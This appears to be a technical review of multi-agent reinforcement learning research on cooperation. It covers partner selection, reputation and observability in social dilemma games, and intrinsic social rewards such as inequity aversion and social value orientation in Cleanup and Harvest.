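In a spatial game, keeping defectors out can create a second dilemma over which agent does the work. A lone territory owner needs no extra reward for using its beam, because it keeps all the apples it protects. When several cooperators share a patch, the one that chases off an intruder loses eating time while the others benefit, so each has an incentive to leave the job to someone else. A gate or membership rule that the game enforces avoids this problem, because no agent has to give up apples to stand guard.

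## What agents must know about each other to choose well

In the original partner-selection experiment, every agent saw every other agent's last move before choosing a partner. Few real populations offer that much information, and agents on a shared map see far less. Later studies of matrix games gave agents less information, and their results show how much information cooperation depends on.

### Direct experience and a single observer

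In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues kept the payoffs and selection rules of the original experiment, but each agent remembered only what others had last done to it. Agents used this memory to pick partners and decide how to play, and fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

The most common outcome was one agent exploiting another, whereas agents paired at random mostly defect against each other. Some agents had learned to cooperate, but their number stopped growing. Agents picked only 1.5 different partners per episode on average, so they knew little about the rest of the population and had no good alternative when a partner began to defect.

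To see how much information was missing, Leung and colleagues let agents use the full list of last moves with some probability, and their own memory otherwise. At a probability of 0.3, mutual cooperation settled at around 85%. Higher probabilities mainly made cooperation spread faster, and at 0.8 the agents cooperated as much as in the original experiment.

Agents can also learn more from the games they already play. In the original design, only the agent that picked its partner updated its selection policy after a game. When both agents did so, mutual cooperation rose to over 40%, even though they still had only direct experience. This suggests that Son and colleagues discard useful experience by training the choosing network only on games the agent started, because games started by a partner also show what playing with that partner earns.

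In the Observer Model, a randomly chosen third agent also watches each game and stores both moves in its memory. In a population of 30, mutual cooperation, averaged over 20 simulations, began to rise sharply after about 12,500 episodes and exceeded 90% after about 17,000. The model keeps the mutual update, which had already raised cooperation from under 20% to just over 40%, so the observer accounts only for the rise beyond that.

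This is a large effect for so little information. An agent plays two games per round on average, one that it starts and one that another agent starts, so it sees two moves directly. Watching one game per round adds two more, for a total of four, far fewer than the 29 it would see in the original design. The watched moves probably help so much because they come from games across the whole population, while an agent keeps playing its own games with the same few partners. With observers, agents picked 4.26 different partners per episode.

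Some populations need more than one observer. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. Mutual cooperation also stayed below 80% when agents explored more, acting at random 5% of the time instead of 1%, because more agents became unconditional cooperators and fewer were left to retaliate against defectors.

Because memories are private, two agents can also hold different records of the same individual. If a defector starts cooperating, agents that last saw it defect will still retaliate.

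### Meeting a stranger

Russell and colleagues used Leung and Turrini's opting-out game but hid a new partner's last move. Each agent learned one policy for its first round with a new partner and another for all later rounds, when it knew the partner's last move.

Within 100 episodes, the agents had learned to defect against strangers. They had also begun to stay with a new partner after the first round, because leaving meant facing another stranger's defection. In later rounds, unconditional cooperation and Tit-for-Tat overtook constant defection only after about 100,000 episodes. Mutual cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes, whereas cooperation in Leung and Turrini's version levelled off at around 85% within 200,000.

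Defecting first protects agents from partners that exploit someone and leave. If everyone cooperated with strangers, an agent that exploited a new partner in every round would earn 100 points per episode, compared with 60 for each member of a lasting cooperative pair. If strangers always defect, that agent earns only 20. Game theorists call this opening period of defection "hazing". Agents that stay together lose little from it, because a pair that defects once and then cooperates still earns 58 points each.

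The agents also need some forgiveness to recover from defection in the first round. Two strict Tit-for-Tat players that both opened with defection would keep defecting until one cooperated by accident. The final populations contained many unconditional cooperators as well as Tit-for-Tat players, so this deadlock was avoidable.

With these payoffs, a single round of hazing does not fully protect against exploitation. If partners always cooperate from the second round, an agent could defect in both the first and second rounds, then leave and repeat this with a new partner. It would earn 1 and 5 points alternately, or 60 in total, slightly more than the 58 earned by each member of a loyal pair. With two rounds of hazing, an agent that exploited each partner in the third round and then left would earn only 44, compared with 56 for each member of a loyal pair.

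When Russell and colleagues let agents learn separate policies for the first round, the second round and all later rounds, most learned to defect in the first two, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Part of the drop comes from the extra round of defection with each new partner. Russell and colleagues also suggest that the greater variety of strategies and frequent switching made it harder to learn which strategies do well in the long run.

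Hazing would take more time in a spatial game, where a single encounter can last hundreds of steps. An episode of the boat race has at most eight crossings, so each crossing spent hazing a new partner would use up at least an eighth of the episode.

### Longer histories and known identities

Knowing more about a candidate doesn't always help agents choose well. Son and colleagues varied how many of a candidate's past moves agents could see and whether they knew who the candidate was. Agents could pick anyone in a population of 32, and the researchers ran each setting 20 times, for 200,000 rounds each time.

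The original selection network received everyone's last moves in a fixed order, so it could learn that a certain position in the list belonged to a good partner. This gave it implicit information about identity that the network playing the game lacked. Son and colleagues' selection network rates candidates one at a time and can distinguish them only by the information in each one's entry. In some runs, that entry included a five-digit code for the candidate's identity, which the playing network also received. Son and colleagues also trained their selection network with soft actor-critic, which rewards agents for keeping their choices varied, instead of Q-learning.

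When agents could not see each other's identities, those that saw one, five or ten past moves ended up with similar levels of mutual cooperation. But cooperation spread fastest when agents saw only one move. Son and colleagues explain that longer histories help defectors choose victims. An agent that retaliates has some defections in its history, while an unconditional cooperator has almost none. A defector that sees ten moves can therefore look for partners that never retaliate.

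When agents saw identities and only one past move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. It recovered to over 50% when they saw five or ten moves. Son and colleagues attribute the fall to some agents having more to learn than others. A defector that nobody picks needs to learn only how to exploit the partner it has chosen, but a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of the agents that pick it. Without identities, an agent faces only two situations, a partner that last cooperated and one that last defected. With 31 identifiable partners, it faces 62, and what it learns from one defector may not carry over to the next.

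The explanation for this result concerns how agents play, and the original experiment produced cooperation even though its selection network could tell agents apart. The result therefore doesn't show that recognising individuals makes agents worse at choosing partners. Giving identities only to the selection network would separate the effect on partner choice from the effect on play.

### Reputation labels and what they mean

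Agents can share a summary of each other's conduct instead of a list of moves. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) gave every agent a public label, either "good" or "bad". A social norm is the rule for updating this label after each game. The table below compares two norms.

| Agent's move | Partner's label | New label under the simple norm | New label under stern judging |
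|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperate | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Defect | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Defect | Bad | Bad | Good |

In the original experiment, Tit-for-Tat players damaged their own records by punishing defectors. Stern judging addresses this problem by letting an agent keep its good label when it defects against a bad partner, but whoever assigns the label must then know the partner's label as well as the agent's move.

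Agents must agree on how to respond to a label, because nothing in the game makes "good" mean "cooperate with this agent". If everyone cooperates with bad agents and defects against good ones, stern judging labels everyone bad, and they all cooperate. This convention works as well as the usual one, but a population split between the two fails to cooperate consistently. If agents also assign the labels themselves, they must agree on a norm for assigning them.

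Anastassacos and colleagues tested the stern judging norm on ten Q-learners, paired at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 5. Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation here, but the learners cooperated hardly more than under a norm that labels everyone bad. Always defecting remains an equilibrium even under a good norm, because an agent gains nothing from a good label if nobody responds to it.

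The learners cooperated reliably once 20% of the population were fixed agents that cooperated only with partners labeled good. These agents made a good label valuable and established what it meant. When a randomly chosen agent, rather than the program, assigned the labels, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%, even with fixed agents as half the population. Adding a reward based on how well an agent's strategy would do against itself raised this to 80%, and the agents usually settled on the simple norm.

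These agents could not choose partners, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels would help them do so. It does show an advantage of the Observer Model, in which a random third agent also watches each game. The observer stores the moves themselves, so the agents don't need to agree on a norm. In a spatial game, though, someone would still have to decide what counts as good conduct.

### Reputation in Cleanup

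The closest evidence from a spatial game comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), in which 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar. Every group played seven episodes in each condition. McKee and colleagues also trained a population of 120 agents for each condition.

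| Average per episode | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Human groups: total score | 1,227 | 982 |
| Human groups: cleaning steps | 396 | 337 |
| Agent groups: total score | 604 | 339 |
| Agent groups: cleaning steps | 422 | 299 |

The game's settings differed for people and agents, so their scores are not comparable. However, groups of both kinds cleaned more and had a higher total score when they had the extra information.

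The agents in this experiment could not choose or leave partners. Unlike self-interested agents, they also had an extra reward term that penalised them mainly for cleaning less than the group's average. The experiment therefore shows that information about conduct can support cooperation among agents whose rewards already depend on how they compare with others, but not that self-interested agents would use this information to choose partners.

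It also changes two things at once, giving players both distinct colours and a record of everyone's cleaning. The record may affect the agents more than being able to recognise each other, because their extra reward depends only on their own cleaning and the group's average. A single bar showing that average might have worked nearly as well.

The human results also support the earlier argument that Cleanup resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. McKee and colleagues counted players with at least 76 cleaning steps in an episode as cooperators. A lone cooperator collected 150 apples on average, compared with about 110 for each player when all five defected, so people had reason to clean when nobody else did, even without a reputation to protect. When the other four cooperated, a defector collected about 466 apples and a cooperator 372.

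Two papers on the same experiment describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. McKee and colleagues say the agents received no information about cleaning more than nine squares away. The later paper, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), says strong noise was added to the information instead. This matters for partner selection because missing information makes a distant cleaner look idle, whereas noise can also make an idle agent look like a cleaner.

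### Building a record from a partial view

In the identifiable condition, the game measured each agent's cleaning, and the agents knew from the start that cleaning was what counted. Hughes and colleagues describe this shared knowledge as a limitation. An agent that had to choose partners from its own observations would need to recognise individuals, remember them and work out what they did while out of sight.

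Even the human players, whose view was 27 squares wide, could not see the whole map in 94.3% of steps. What an agent sees also depends on where it stands. Suppose one agent spends half its time at the river and another never leaves the apples. An observer who stays among the apples sees both eating whenever they are in view. The only sign of the first agent's work is that it is often absent, but an agent exploring a distant corner would be absent too.

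The Observer Model avoids this bias by choosing observers at random. In a spatial game, the agents at the river can best see who cleans, and most of them are cleaners too. Cleaners might therefore learn to recognise each other while free-riders learn little about who cleans, which could help cooperators find partners. No one appears to have tested this.

To recognise each other, agents also need a mark that stays visible and a reason to learn it. In the boat race, they could identify each other by their badges, but many relied on colour instead.

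How long a record lasts also matters. In McKee and colleagues' experiment, an agent's cleaning record shrinks by 3% at each step and grows by 1 whenever the agent cleans. Past cleaning loses half its weight in about 23 steps and 95% in about 100. This fast decay suits a reward for recent effort, but it could mislead an agent choosing a partner, because groups in the identifiable condition tended to take turns at the river. Suppose five agents each clean for 50 steps and then eat for 200 while the others take their turns. An agent's record is about 26 when its turn ends but below 0.1 just before its next turn. Out-for-Tat, applied to this record, would break up the group even though every agent did a fair share.

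### How accurate the record must be

The policy-gradient model of Out-for-Tat gives a rough idea of how much error partner selection can tolerate. With perfect records, always cooperating over two rounds gains b × Var − 2c, where Var is the variance of cooperation rates. Now suppose that each recorded move is wrong with probability e. Cooperating then raises an agent's chance of a good record from e to 1 − e, a difference of 1 − 2e instead of 1. The partner's record becomes less informative by the same factor, so the gain becomes

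gain = b × (1 − 2e)² × Var − 2c

In the earlier example with b = 20, c = 1 and Var = 0.16, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.05 if 10% of recorded moves are wrong and to −0.85 if 20% are. Longer episodes would make a good partner worth more, so the gain would stay positive at higher error rates.

This calculation assumes that errors are random. On a map, errors depend on who is watching, so an agent could learn to clean only when others are near enough to see it.

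### What a partner record must contain

The following specification for a spatial game combines these results with the earlier problems in scoring conduct.

| Item in the record | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|
| A mark that identifies the agent for as long as the record lasts | Agents confuse individuals or judge them by a shared trait such as colour, and a defector can lose its bad record |
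| A measure of conduct that is the same for all candidates | Agents cannot compare candidates, or disagree about which of them cooperate |
| How long the observer watched, and whether the candidate had a chance to cooperate or defect | A cleaner out of sight looks like a free-rider, and a defector with nothing to take looks like a cooperator |
| The age of each observation | Agents trust a partner that has started to defect and avoid one that has stopped |
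| Enough history to cover a full rotation of tasks | Agents that take turns look like free-riders between turns |
| The standing of whoever the act affected | Punishing a defector looks the same as exploiting a cooperator |
| A separate value for "unknown" | Agents treat strangers as cooperators, which invites exploitation, or as defectors without being able to tell them from proven ones |

A record this complete would also help defectors find the most generous partners, as the longer histories did in Son and colleagues' experiment. Requiring both agents to agree to a partnership would limit this exploitation, because a cooperator could check the defector's record before accepting.

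## Adding intrinsic rewards for social outcomes

Besides giving agents better information to help them find good partners, researchers can change the reward agents learn from. They do this with an intrinsic reward, which the training program calculates and either adds to the game's own reward or uses in its place. Many of these rewards depend on how agents share the payoffs. In a matrix game the shares are clear after every round, but in a spatial game they emerge only over many steps.

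### Moral rewards in matrix games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned ideas from moral philosophy into rewards for pairs of agents that repeatedly play a matrix game. The agents learn from these rewards instead of their game payoffs. If r is an agent's payoff in a round and r′ is its partner's, the rewards are:

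- Utilitarian: r + r′, the pair's total payoff.
- Deontological: −5 if the agent defects against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and 0 otherwise.
- Equality: 1 − |r − r′| / (r + r′), which is 1 when both payoffs are the same.
- Kindness: 5 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, whatever its partner does.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), by the same researchers, adds an antisocial counterpart to each. An anti-utilitarian agent earns the negative of the total payoff. A malicious deontological agent earns 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated on its last move, and an aggressive agent earns 5 for any defection. An inequality agent earns |r − r′| / (r + r′), so it does best when one player exploits the other.

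This second study uses the payoffs of Anastassacos and colleagues. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and gives its partner 3, so the utilitarian reward favours cooperation against any partner. The equality reward is 1 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 otherwise, so it favours matching the partner's move. The deontological reward gives no reward for cooperating and penalises only one kind of defection, so an agent facing a known defector has no immediate reason to prefer either move.

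### Mixed populations with partner selection

The 2024 experiments put 16 agents in the partner-selection game of Anastassacos and colleagues for 30,000 episodes. There were nine types of agent, including selfish ones, and each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. The table gives averages over 20 runs for five of the nine populations.

| Majority type | Cooperation in the whole population | Behaviour of the selfish agent |
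|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | About 70% by the end | Cooperated at first, but only about 10% of the time later on |
| Kindness | About 70% by the end, after a dip to 60% | Mostly defected |
| Deontological | About 60% | Mostly defected |
| Equality | Lower than in the three populations above, and unstable | Cooperated nearly 40% of the time |
| Anti-utilitarian | Lowest of all nine | Mostly defected |

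Selfish agents also mostly defected when they were the majority, although entirely selfish populations had come to cooperate in the same game. A likely reason is that many of the moral agents don't retaliate, unlike the Tit-for-Tat players in the earlier experiment. If they defect, a kind agent loses its reward and a utilitarian agent lowers the total by 2 points. Selfish agents often picked deontological, kind, utilitarian and inequality agents, which they could exploit. Adding prosocial agents to a population can therefore weaken the pressure on selfish agents to cooperate.

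Equality agents may have had more influence because their reward makes them behave rather like Tit-for-Tat players. An equality agent does best by matching its partner's next move, and its only clue to that is the partner's last move. If it copies the last move, a selfish partner has a reason to cooperate. But the reward doesn't favour cooperation itself, and pairs in this population reached equal payoffs through mutual defection as often as through mutual cooperation.

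Deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, but they mostly picked anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then exploited them. Their reward includes a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that last cooperated, but none for defecting against one that last defected. Since an agent sometimes defects at random, choosing defectors is the safest way to obey the norm. Deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of any type, though their intrinsic rewards were often high.

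An intrinsic reward can thus encourage both good conduct and poor partner choice. Designers could avoid this by using the moral reward to train the network that plays the game and the game payoff to train the network that selects partners. A deontological agent that always cooperates would earn 3 from each cooperator and 0 from each defector, so its selection network would learn to choose cooperators.

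### Which rewards work in a Markov game

The utilitarian reward carries over directly to Markov games, because adding up both agents' rewards at every step gives the same total as adding up their returns, regardless of when each agent earns its rewards. But the sum is a noisy signal, because an agent also receives credit for apples that others collected without its help. Hughes and colleagues say that this problem gets worse as the number of agents grows, and that agents in realistic settings may not have access to the group's total reward.

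Sharing rewards may also leave one agent with all the work. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Cleanup on the average of both agents' rewards. In all ten runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other ate almost all the apples. In a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, the pair earned 0.18 points per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish agents.

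The deontological and kindness rewards need labelled actions, which a spatial game doesn't have. A designer could label cleaning as cooperation in Cleanup, but a kindness reward of 5 per cleaning step would be worth as much as five apples. If this reward replaced the game's reward, as it does in the matrix experiments, five kind agents would all stay at the river and leave the apples uneaten. Agents would also earn it for spraying clean water unless the designer checked that each spray removed some waste. The deontological reward also needs a score for the other agent's recent conduct, so any errors in that score would make the reward wrong too.

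The equality reward fails because agents on a map rarely earn points at the same step. Suppose two agents earn (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1) at the next. Their totals are equal, but the reward is 0 at both steps. When neither agent earns anything, as is common in Harvest, the reward is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Fines cause another problem for the equality formula. In Hughes and colleagues' versions of Harvest and Cleanup, an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 from another. If the payoffs are −1 and −50, the formula gives 1 + 49/51, or about 1.96, so an agent would receive almost twice as much reward for fining someone as for perfect equality.

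### Inequity aversion with smoothed rewards

Hughes and colleagues solve the timing problem by comparing running totals. They start from an economic model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning either less or more than others. In a Markov game with N agents, the reward of agent i at each step becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

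where the sums run over all other agents j. The α term penalises an agent for being behind others, which the paper compares to envy, and the β term penalises it for being ahead, which the paper compares to guilt. Each e is a smoothed reward:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a constant that controls how fast past rewards fade. If γλ = 0.975, the smoothed rewards in the example above are 1 and 0 after the first step, and 0.975 and 1 after the second. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.025, so the agents are nearly equal, as they should be. The formula also works when nobody earns anything, because it subtracts rewards instead of dividing them.

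The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Smoothing greatly increases the effect of the guilt weight, β. With γλ = 0.975, the smoothed reward of an agent that earns steadily approaches 40 times what it earns per step, so a weight of 0.05 on the smoothed gap acts like a weight of 2 on the difference in per-step earnings.

A simplified argument by Hughes and colleagues shows why this is important. Let defectors earn d and cooperators a smaller amount c in the short term, and let a share p of a large group cooperate. A defector is ahead of the group's average by p(d − c). If g is the effective weight of guilt, its reward is

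d − g × p × (d − c)

which is less than c once g × p exceeds 1. With g = 2, cooperating pays more as soon as over half the group cooperates, but with g = 0.05 it never does. The argument also explains why guilt only works when enough agents have it.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a high collective return, with two of them regularly doing much of the cleaning. A guilty agent that is ahead can quickly close the gap by cleaning, because this produces more apples for the others to eat. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, since punishing free-riders doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

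In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make harvesting sustainable. It immediately fined agents that ate too fast, but the group lost a large part of its gains to fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, guilt stopped helping in Cleanup and envy stopped helping in Harvest. Agents therefore seem to benefit because the penalty arrives soon after the selfish act, long before the apples run out.

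Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Partner selection might not protect them, because they might choose their partners badly. Suppose a guilty agent can play Cleanup with either a partner that always cleans and never eats or a free-rider. With the cleaner, each apple the guilty agent eats is worth 1 point but eventually brings a guilt penalty of about 2. With the free-rider, it is rarely ahead, so it keeps the full value of the few apples it gets. If it chose partners based on this reward, guilt included, it might prefer the free-rider, much as the deontological agents preferred defectors.

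### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target for how to divide rewards between itself and others. They express the actual division as an angle:

θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others, both smoothed over time. An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means that the others get everything. An agent that earns 3 while the others average 1 is at about 18°. Its training reward is

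Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |θ_target − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters. The target is the agent's social value orientation, a term from psychology.

The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so it is the same whether everyone earns 1 apple or 100. A target of 45° therefore penalises an agent for taking more than the others, but doesn't encourage it to produce anything for the group.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table shows the average collective return, with an equality score in brackets. The score is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples.

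| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

When every agent had a target of 90°, most of them worked for the group and a few ate nearly all the apples. Someone has to receive the rewards that others give up, so agents with identical targets took fixed roles. The median return, which falls when a few agents take most of the rewards, was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 vs. 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 vs. 4.2 in Cleanup).

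McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no uniform population had that target. An agent with a 75° target still has an incentive to collect some apples for itself, which might be enough to avoid the extreme division of roles. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared at 45°, where mixing hardly changed the return in Cleanup. More variation in targets went with a higher median return only in HarvestPatch, and only when the average target was high.

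In two of the 75° populations, agents with higher targets were more cooperative than the rest. In Cleanup, they cleaned more waste and often went to the river before the apples ran out. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and stayed further from other agents. Keeping apart protects the patches, but it would be easy to mistake for avoiding bad partners, since these agents might keep the same distance from cooperators and defectors.

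### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues combine concern for others' rewards with concern for equality in a single formula. For two agents it is

u = (α R^ρ + (1 − α) R′^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the agent's own return from the current step onwards and R′ is the other agent's. The number α sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it cares about fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values penalise inequality. With α = 0.5, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 at ρ = 1 but only 4 at ρ = 0.5, while returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5 either way. Since fines can make returns negative, the full formula treats gains and losses separately.

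Using returns is another way to avoid the timing problem, because an apple that the other agent eats later still counts. It also credits an agent that cleans now for apples that appear afterwards, whereas smoothed rewards include only past rewards.

In the version of Cleanup with an unreliable cleaning beam, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the new reward, but in only two with inequity aversion. The pair earned 0.31 points per step with the new reward, compared with 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.18 with the utilitarian reward. The advantage was smaller when the beam worked normally, with both agents cleaning in six runs compared with three under inequity aversion.

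These agents had α = 0.3, so they gave more weight to the other agent's return than to their own. They also earned more than the alternatives in Harvest, but all methods used the same single random seed, so the difference could be due to chance. In groups of five in Harvest, stronger fairness preferences made no clear difference except at an extreme setting.

### Evolving the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved the intrinsic reward instead of choosing a formula for it. Each agent in a population of 50 has a small neural network that turns the smoothed rewards of all five players in a game into an intrinsic reward. Within an episode, the agent learns from the sum of this reward and the game's own reward. Over many episodes, the program copies and slightly changes the reward networks that lead to high returns.

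When the program formed groups at random, evolved reward networks didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent with a generous reward network helps others that have no reason to reciprocate, so evolution selects for selfish networks.

Wang and colleagues then tried assortative matchmaking, which ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those with similar ranks. For Cleanup, the ranking used the number of steps each agent had spent cleaning in the last episode. With this grouping, the evolved reward networks led to very high returns in both games. Generous agents now played mostly with other generous agents, so they did well enough for their reward networks to survive selection.

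Grouping cooperators together was not enough to make self-interested agents cooperate. This result bears directly on partner selection, although the agents do not choose whom they meet. Without reward networks, agents grouped in this way earned no more than the selfish baseline, about zero in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

The likely reason is that an agent benefits from a good ranking only in the next episode, while it learns from rewards within the current one. It therefore doesn't learn to clean in order to get better partners later. The same could happen if agents chose partners from a menu before each episode. Unless they learned from returns that extend over several episodes, they would have no reason to account for how their conduct affects who picks them later.

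For Harvest, the program ranked agents as more cooperative if they earned less than the group average. This measure also raises the ranking of agents that are bad at finding apples or have lost points to fines. An agent choosing partners by such a score could easily avoid skilled cooperators.

Wang and colleagues also evolved cooperation with random groups. All five players in an episode use the same reward network, and evolution selects these networks by the group's total return. This worked as well as assortative matchmaking. In Cleanup, it was apparently enough to give agents an intrinsic reward when others were rewarded. Harvest seems to need a more complicated reward, perhaps because agents there must also respond to others eating too much.

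### Random and uncertain social preferences

The intrinsic rewards described so far are permanent. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) changes them in every training episode and removes them before testing. Each episode starts by randomly dividing agents into teams, whose members receive a share of each other's rewards. Agent i learns from Σ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ is the weight given to agent j's reward rⱼ. Each agent observes these weights with random noise added, and also observes its own noise level, which differs from agent to agent.

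Baker first used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and −2 for being exploited. If an agent gives weight w to its partner's payoff and 1 − w to its own, it earns 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 4 − 6w by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 6w − 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better in a single round when w is above 1/3. Two teammates have weights above this level about three quarters of the time, while agents on different teams give each other's payoffs zero weight.

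An agent that can't observe its weights clearly can use its partner's behaviour as evidence about them. If the partner cooperates, the two are probably teammates, so the agent should cooperate too. Uncertain agents therefore learn to reciprocate. An agent that knows it has no teammates then has a selfish reason to cooperate, because its partner may be uncertain and cooperate in return.

In testing, each agent was told that it shared no rewards with anyone. Agents trained this way still cooperated with each other and defected more against a partner that always defected, while agents trained selfishly always defected. When all agents saw the same noisy weights, they ended up defecting, which supports the idea that differences in knowledge matter.

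In a version with three agents, pairs took turns playing while the third watched. Agents learned to treat a new partner according to how it had behaved towards someone else. This is a simple form of reputation, which the agents stored in their own memory instead of reading from a list.

### Forming teams

Baker then tested whether agents could form teams. In an abstract game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents picks another agent or sits out the round. Two agents that pick each other earn 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it picked gains 1. Selfish agents learned to sit out or otherwise averaged zero reward, while agents trained with random social preferences formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode.

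Baker describes the game as a possible Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent can abandon its partner for a third agent. Suppose Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still picks her. If payoffs are summed, she earns 2 from pairing with Eve and 1 from Bob's choice. But if Eve is already picking Alice, Alice also earns 3 by staying with Bob. The temptation to betray a partner is therefore weak, and the game mainly tests whether agents can settle on pairs.

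Oasis is a team formation game set in a simulated physical world, where three agents can move around, eat food and attack each other. Agents earn 1 point for each step they stay alive. When they die, they lose 100 points and return 100 steps later. There is only enough food for two, so two agents can do well by keeping the third away from it.

Selfish agents died often, and deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. Agents trained with random preferences died less and earned more. When training included the most uncertainty, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition.

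Among the experiments with intrinsic rewards, Oasis comes closest to partner selection in a spatial game, because agents decide during play whom to attack and whom to leave alone. But it rewards excluding one agent from scarce food, regardless of how that agent has behaved. A coalition could form just because two agents attacked the same target first. Learning was also slow, at about 3.8 million episodes per 1,000 training iterations, and agents in fixed teams still did better.

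Random preferences also raised returns in Cleanup and Harvest, but the uncertainty made no difference in these games. This suggests that sharing rewards during training was enough, and that the agents may not have needed the reciprocity that uncertainty produced in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Caring about particular neighbours

In the methods above, agents usually care about everyone in the group or about a randomly assigned team. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, place agents in a fixed social network and let their rewards depend on their position in it. The network is separate from the map, so two linked agents may be far apart in Harvest or Cleanup. An agent's total reward is its own plus weighted sums of the rewards of three groups:

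- all its direct neighbours,
- neighbours with whom it shares a third neighbour, so that the three form a triangle,
- neighbours on a shortest path to the agent that links the most others.

The weights can differ, so one agent may care about all its neighbours and another only about those in a triangle. If all agents are linked to each other and give every neighbour a weight of 1, they all learn from the utilitarian sum.

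Changing these preferences affected how often agents fired at others in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. Gao and Ventresca wanted to study such shifts, not to resolve the dilemmas. They also measured whether rewards went to agents that connect otherwise separate parts of the network. This measure cannot detect any change when all agents have equivalent positions, as in a ring, where it is always 0.5.

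The network doesn't change during play, so agents never choose whose rewards affect their own. If they could add and remove links, partner selection would determine part of their reward. An agent might then drop a neighbour for earning little, even if, in Cleanup, that neighbour could be the one that did the cleaning.

### What agents must know about others' rewards

Some methods use other agents' rewards only in training, while others also supply them during play. This matters for partner selection because an agent that sees others' rewards during play has extra information about potential partners.

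| Method | Needed for training | Supplied during play |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | The group's total reward at each step | Nothing about others' rewards |
| Deontological and kindness rewards | Labelled actions, but no rewards of others | The partner's last move, in the matrix experiments |
| Inequity aversion | Every agent's smoothed reward | Every agent's smoothed reward |
| Social value orientation | The others' average smoothed reward | Nothing about others' rewards |
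| Evolved reward networks | Every agent's smoothed reward or expected future reward | The agent's own last intrinsic reward, which depends on the others' rewards |
| Altruism with fairness | Every agent's return from each step onwards | Nothing about others' rewards |
| Random social preferences | A weighted sum of teammates' rewards | The sharing weights, which show in testing that nobody shares rewards |
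| Network preferences | The rewards of particular neighbours | Nothing about others' rewards |

Smoothed rewards would mislead an agent choosing partners, because they show how much another agent has earned but not how it earned it. In Cleanup, a free-rider that spends its time eating has a high smoothed reward, and an agent that spends its time cleaning has a low one. An agent that picked partners with high rewards would end up with free-riders, while one that picked partners with low rewards might get cleaners or agents that are bad at finding food.

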